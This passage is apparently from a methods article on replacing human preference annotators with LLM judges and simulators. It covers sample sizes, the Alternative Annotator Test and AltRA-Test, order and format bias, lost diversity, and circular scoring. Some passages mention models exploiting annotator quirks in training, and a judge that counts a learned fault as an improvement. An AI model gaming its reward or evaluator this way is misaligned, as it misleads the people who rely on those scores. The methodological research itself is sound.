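The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The 0.25 is the variance of a single win or loss when the two are almost equally likely, and the 0.03 is the lead over an even split.

Now suppose that people make the comparisons and agree with each other 63% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, each person is right 75.5% of the time. The lead shrinks from 3 percentage points to $0.03 \times (2 \times 0.755 - 1)$, or about 1.5 points. Because $n$ depends on the square of the lead, the researcher needs

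$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1} = \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 3.85$$

times as many comparisons, where $p$ is the chance that a label is right and $A$ is the raw agreement. That makes about 8,400.

| Raw agreement | Multiplier | Comparisons to detect a 53% win rate | Comparisons to detect a 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2,200 | 190 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 2,700 | 240 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3,600 | 320 |
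| 70% | 2.5 | 5,400 | 490 |
| 63% | 3.85 | 8,400 | 750 |

At \$1.30 per label, 8,400 human comparisons cost about \$10,900, while 2,200 comparisons from AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluators cost about \$26. Noise matters much less when differences are large, so a researcher who expects a 60% win rate can afford to use human annotators.

An experiment with a simulator can need even fewer comparisons if it uses the simulator's exact probabilities. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained their models on randomly drawn labels but evaluated them with these probabilities. If the simulator gives an answer a 57% chance of winning, the evaluation records 0.57 instead of a random win or loss. Two labels drawn for the same pair matched 62% of the time in their simulator, which implies that the probabilities have a variance of only about 0.06 if neither side has much of an advantage overall. Replacing 0.25 with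 0.06 in the formula reduces the number of comparisons from 2,200 to about 520. No human study can do this, because people give only their choice and not the probability behind it.

All of these savings concern random error. Suppose instead that two models are equally good, but a bias toward longer answers gives the new, wordier model 53% of the wins. With 2,200 labels, the researcher has an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that one model is better, and with 8,400 labels this mistake is almost certain. A simulator with the same bias would lead to the same mistake, though the experiment would cost \$100 instead of \$10,900.

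### Does low agreement justify using a model?

People agree only 63% of the time, but that alone doesn't show that a model should do the labelling.

Better instructions may raise low agreement among human annotators. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that judge responses about images, had three people label each example. The rate at which annotators did not disagree about a comparison rose from 63% to 75% after the instructions were improved. In the first pilot of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, annotators decided in one step whether a TikTok comment was hostile to immigrants, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.175. The next pilot asked two simpler questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha was then 0.49. Some of the change may be due to different annotators and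 comments, but switching to a model after the first pilot would have been premature.

Annotators may also disagree because they have different preferences. If 75.5% of people prefer a short answer on every pair and 24.5% prefer a detailed one, two people picked at random will agree 63% of the time, the same rate as if everyone had the same preference but chose wrongly 24.5% of the time. In the first case, a model that always picks the short answer is perfectly consistent, but it leaves out the preferences of about a quarter of the people instead of correcting mistakes.

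Finally, a model can give consistent labels that are wrong. A model that always gives the same label for a pair but picks the worse answer on 30% of pairs is right 70% of the time, no matter how often it is asked. The annotators above are each right 75.5% of the time, and because their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 85% of the time.

Agreement among human annotators helps a researcher decide how many labels to buy. The researcher also has to compare a model's labels with human labels on the same items to decide whether the model can do the labeling instead.

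### Comparing a model with the people it would replace

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for that comparison. It doesn't need a correct answer for each item, only several people's labels:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, how many of the remaining people chose the same label as the model and how many chose the same label as that person.
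3. The model earns a point on an item if it matches at least as many of the others as the person does. The person earns a point if the reverse is true, so both earn a point when they tie. Each side's share of possible points is its advantage probability.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's advantage probability is higher than the person's minus a margin, written $\varepsilon$. If so, the model wins against that person.
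5. The researcher repeats this with each person set aside, and applies a correction because several tests produce more false wins than one. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin exists because model labels are cheaper, so a slightly worse model may still be worth using. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

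The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose three people compare 100 pairs of answers with no tie option, and the researcher sets the first person aside. A pair can separate that person from the model only if their choices differ and the other two people agree. Suppose this happens on 32 pairs, and the other two side with the person on 18 and with the model on 14. The remaining 68 pairs are ties, which count for both, so the person's advantage probability is 0.86 and the model's is 0.82. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.057. That difference is 2.8 standard errors below the 0.2 margin used for experts, which is enough to justify replacing the person with the model, but only 1.1 below the 0.1 margin used for crowdworkers, which is not enough.

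This makes some sense, since experts cost more and usually set a higher standard. But a model can pass without being better than the people. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a model exactly as noisy as the human annotators passed with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, though not at margins below 0.1.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators compared two conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of MT-Bench items, about the rate at which the experts agreed with each other (66%), but it did not win against any of the three experts. These models are now old, and most items had labels from only two experts, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Still, it shows that a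 model may not pass even if it matches people about as often as they match each other.

The test also depends on good annotators, because a researcher could make a model look better by comparing it with careless ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore want everyone to publish the agreement among the human annotators along with the result. Skewed labels can also make the result misleading. On one measure of summary quality, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model to pass without examples in its prompt was Mistral, the one that also gave mostly top scores.

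Calderon and colleagues' test is suitable for choosing a replacement annotator, but it could reject a simulator for being as noisy as people. They prove that when people choose between fixed labels, the best possible model under the test always predicts the majority's choice. Such a model suits someone who wants the most reliable label for each pair. AlpacaFarm, however, needed inconsistent labels to reproduce over-optimization, and adding random flips to a simulator would lower its score on the test.

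### When each person labels only a few items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item. Crowdworkers often stop after a few items, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets would not have met. Its test requires at least three human labels for each item, but anyone can provide them.

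A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and computes alpha again. The researchers repeat this 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than an allowed margin:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

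A substitute passes if replacing one of the three labels with its own increases disagreement by no more than 10%. MultiPref, the set of comparisons that Jha used, has a human alpha of 0.28, so the margin is 0.072 and the mixed panel's alpha must stay above about 0.21. Alpha rose to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the substitute, but fell to 0.12 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, far too low to pass.

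The margin is more generous than it sounds, because one of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel is still between two people. The whole allowed increase in disagreement can come from the two pairs that include the model, so the model can disagree with people 15% more than people disagree with each other. On MultiPref, a model could in principle pass with an alpha with people just above 0.17, compared with 0.28 between people.

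Simulations with known correct labels suggest that the test usually makes the right decision. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of simulated models that were less noisy than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were noisier. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the less noisy models. The researchers could check this on real data only for a set of photographs with known contents. On those photographs, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

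Across all 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Results depended most on the task, with every model passing on sentiment in restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. For two equally common labels, 63% agreement corresponds to an alpha of 0.26, just above that minimum. Four datasets of preferences about generated images, video and speech fell below 0.2, with alphas from 0.01 to 0.12. When alpha is that low, a researcher should first find out why people disagree.

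### Models and crowdworkers reading political texts

Some of the best evidence that models can replace annotators comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 published studies. Text coding means sorting passages into categories under written rules (a codebook), for example marking whether a statement is about taxes. The three researchers, all PhD students, coded the texts without discussing them. Thirteen language models and 165 crowdworkers used the same codebooks.

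On 20 texts from each of the 14 studies, the models' average alpha with the students was 0.329, and the crowdworkers' was 0.199. The average difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.23, and the models agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did in 11 studies. Both averages are lower than they would be on typical texts, because half of the 20 texts were those the models disagreed on most.

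The comparison is with the three students, not the people who coded the texts for the original studies. The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. But in three studies, Nakamura and colleagues could compare themselves with the original coders, and they found no sign that they disagreed with those coders more than with each other.

They also coded a random sample of 100 texts per study. In the seven studies with clearer categories, the students' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with the students of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28 and the models' was 0.29 to 0.44. Models also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the students. Two randomly chosen models would disagree on about 25% of those texts, compared with about 8% of the texts on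 which the students were unanimous.

The same pattern held for five political scientists who coded texts from two of the studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time where the models didn't. Disagreement between several models can therefore help a researcher decide which items need more human labels.

Preference pairs are harder to simulate than codebook labels, because a codebook defines what the label should mean, while "more helpful" leaves much of that to the annotator. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the codebook for one study, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A detailed definition of "helpful" might also raise agreement in a relabelled SHP, but part of the improvement would come from telling annotators what to prefer. That is fine if the developer wants labels that follow a policy, but not if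 the aim is to learn what people like.

### Order, format and lost diversity

A model's labels can also depend on the order of the answers. Swapping two responses reversed the choices of Jha's LLM judges on 24% to 45% of items. Randomizing the order prevents this bias from favouring either method but turns it into random noise. If the reversed pairs carry no information about quality, a researcher needs between 1.7 and 3.3 times as many comparisons. The upper figure is almost as large as the increase required when people agree 63% of the time. A reward model avoids the problem because it scores each response separately.

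The format of the question is harder to deal with because there is no neutral format to average towards. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of 25,974 comments as hostile to immigrants when it answered two simpler questions, and 30.2% when it answered a single one. In the study's main result, small classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost, but only when GPT-5.2 used the two-question format. The classifiers trained on model labels also had the advantage of more training data, with 24,774 labels against 3,800. The researchers still needed a test set labelled by people to compare the classifiers.

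A reasonable approach is to test prompt formats on a small human-labelled sample, choose one before running the experiment, and keep it fixed. Otherwise a researcher could keep changing the prompt until the favoured method wins. A result isn't reliable if it changes under a second format that did equally well on the sample.

Lost diversity is a more serious objection, because a model can pass a test against the whole pool of annotators while misrepresenting part of it. *AltRA-Test* includes an example from DICES-350, in which people from various backgrounds judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed with Latinx annotators.

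Testing each group requires at least three labels per item from every group, which quickly becomes expensive. *AltRA-Test* also offers a stricter version that rejects a model if it makes the labels much more consistent, since this can hide real variation. Each model gives only one label per item in these tests, and *AltRA-Test* leaves to later work whether a model can reproduce a 60/40 split.

Whether a simulated annotator is the better choice depends on the experiment. To test a method that learns separate preferences for different users, a researcher can invent two groups with known tastes and check whether the method finds them. But a researcher who wants to claim that a chatbot serves Latinx users as well as it serves other users has to ask Latinx users.

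### Scoring with a judge that learned from the same data

Evaluation is circular when a model trained on SHP is scored by SteamSHP, which was also trained on SHP. Suppose such a model answers a fifth of askculinary questions with a joke and otherwise equals its rival. If people reject the joke every time, the model wins 40% of comparisons. If SteamSHP has learned from the votes to favour jokes and scores the joke higher every time, the model wins 60%, so a fault it learned in training is counted as an improvement.

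Human annotators can cause the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training language models on human comparisons, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who supplied its training labels. A good result shows only that the model satisfied those people, whose judgments may not capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirks in how they label.

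Afzali and colleagues got a small gain of 1.9 points on SHP by replacing the original labels with a small language model's, but circular scoring may explain part of it. The small model and SteamSHP-Large, which did the scoring, both learned from SHP labels. Each turns many erratic votes into one consistent pattern, so the two may resemble each other more than either resembles the votes on a single thread. That resemblance could produce the gain even if people liked both sets of answers equally. Chance could also account for some of it, since cost limited Afzali and colleagues to one run of each experiment.

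In fairness, the Qwen models also did better with the small model's labels on Anthropic's data, where a different reward model did the scoring. Circular scoring also distorts a comparison less when both methods have learned the shared bias equally well, since neither then gains an advantage from it. SteamSHP is a sensible judge for a developer who only wants to predict Reddit votes, as long as the test threads are new.

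Using a judge with no connection to SHP removes this loop, but that judge may also favor long or confident answers. If the annotators favor them too, neither replacement test will reveal this preference, because both treat agreement with people as success. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that it can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the annotators. To find those mistakes, someone has to check the facts or compare answers that differ only in length or tone.

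### Planning the experiment

A developer who wants to filter SHP by vote lead can start by writing down a question that a simulator can settle, such as "Does a minimum lead of 20 votes recover the underlying preferences better than a minimum score ratio of 2?" A reward model's scores can serve as the underlying preferences, and simulated voters can cast votes with odds that depend on those scores. Whether people will like the resulting chatbot more is a separate question, and the developer should plan to ask people.

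Next, five people could each compare the comments in 100 SHP pairs without seeing the Reddit scores, which would cost \$650 at \$1.30 per label. Collecting several labels per pair is worth the money here because it shows which pairs divide people, and the developer can check whether the simulator is also uncertain about them. The labels are also enough for either of the replacement tests. But if the simulator matches the majority on 65 of the 100 pairs, the true agreement rate could be from about 55% to 74%. That is precise enough to reject a bad simulator but not to choose between two decent ones.

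Then the developer should vary the amount of noise. Shen and colleagues cite earlier human agreement of 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries. If errors are random, these figures correspond to flip rates of 16% and 14%, and 63% agreement corresponds to about 25%. Reward models in their experiments held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, so flip rates from 0% to 40% cover both realistic noise and the point where methods start to fail. The developer should also vary the kind of noise, for example by adding herding or giving every joke a few extra votes. If the vote-lead filter beats the other methods with random errors but does worse than them with herding, the simulation can't show which method is better for SHP until someone measures how much herding the dataset contains.

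Finally, the developer should repeat the main comparison with human annotators. The simulator can test fifty variations cheaply, so people only need to compare the best one with the current method. If the simulator predicts a 60% win rate, about 750 human labels are enough, and they cost roughly \$1,000. If it predicts 53%, the human test costs over ten times as much, and the developer may decide that such a small improvement isn't worth confirming. Checking the result with a simulator from a different model family costs less than using people, but it provides weaker evidence.

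Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used both model judges and human annotators. They studied image generators that write a plan before drawing, and replaced the plan with other text to see what it contributes. Their main findings, such as that filler text as long as the plan didn't improve the images, held up with a second judge model and two human annotators. Some smaller differences disappeared. In one generator, the first judge rated a sentence from an outside language model 0.13 points above the generator's own plan on a two-point scale, but the difference was 0.00 with the second judge. The first judge also rated a short correct description 0.24 points above the generator's plan, but the two annotators, who looked at 40 prompts, put the difference at 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. Forty prompts are too few to prove the judge wrong, and the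 researchers cautiously claimed only that the description works as well as the plan.
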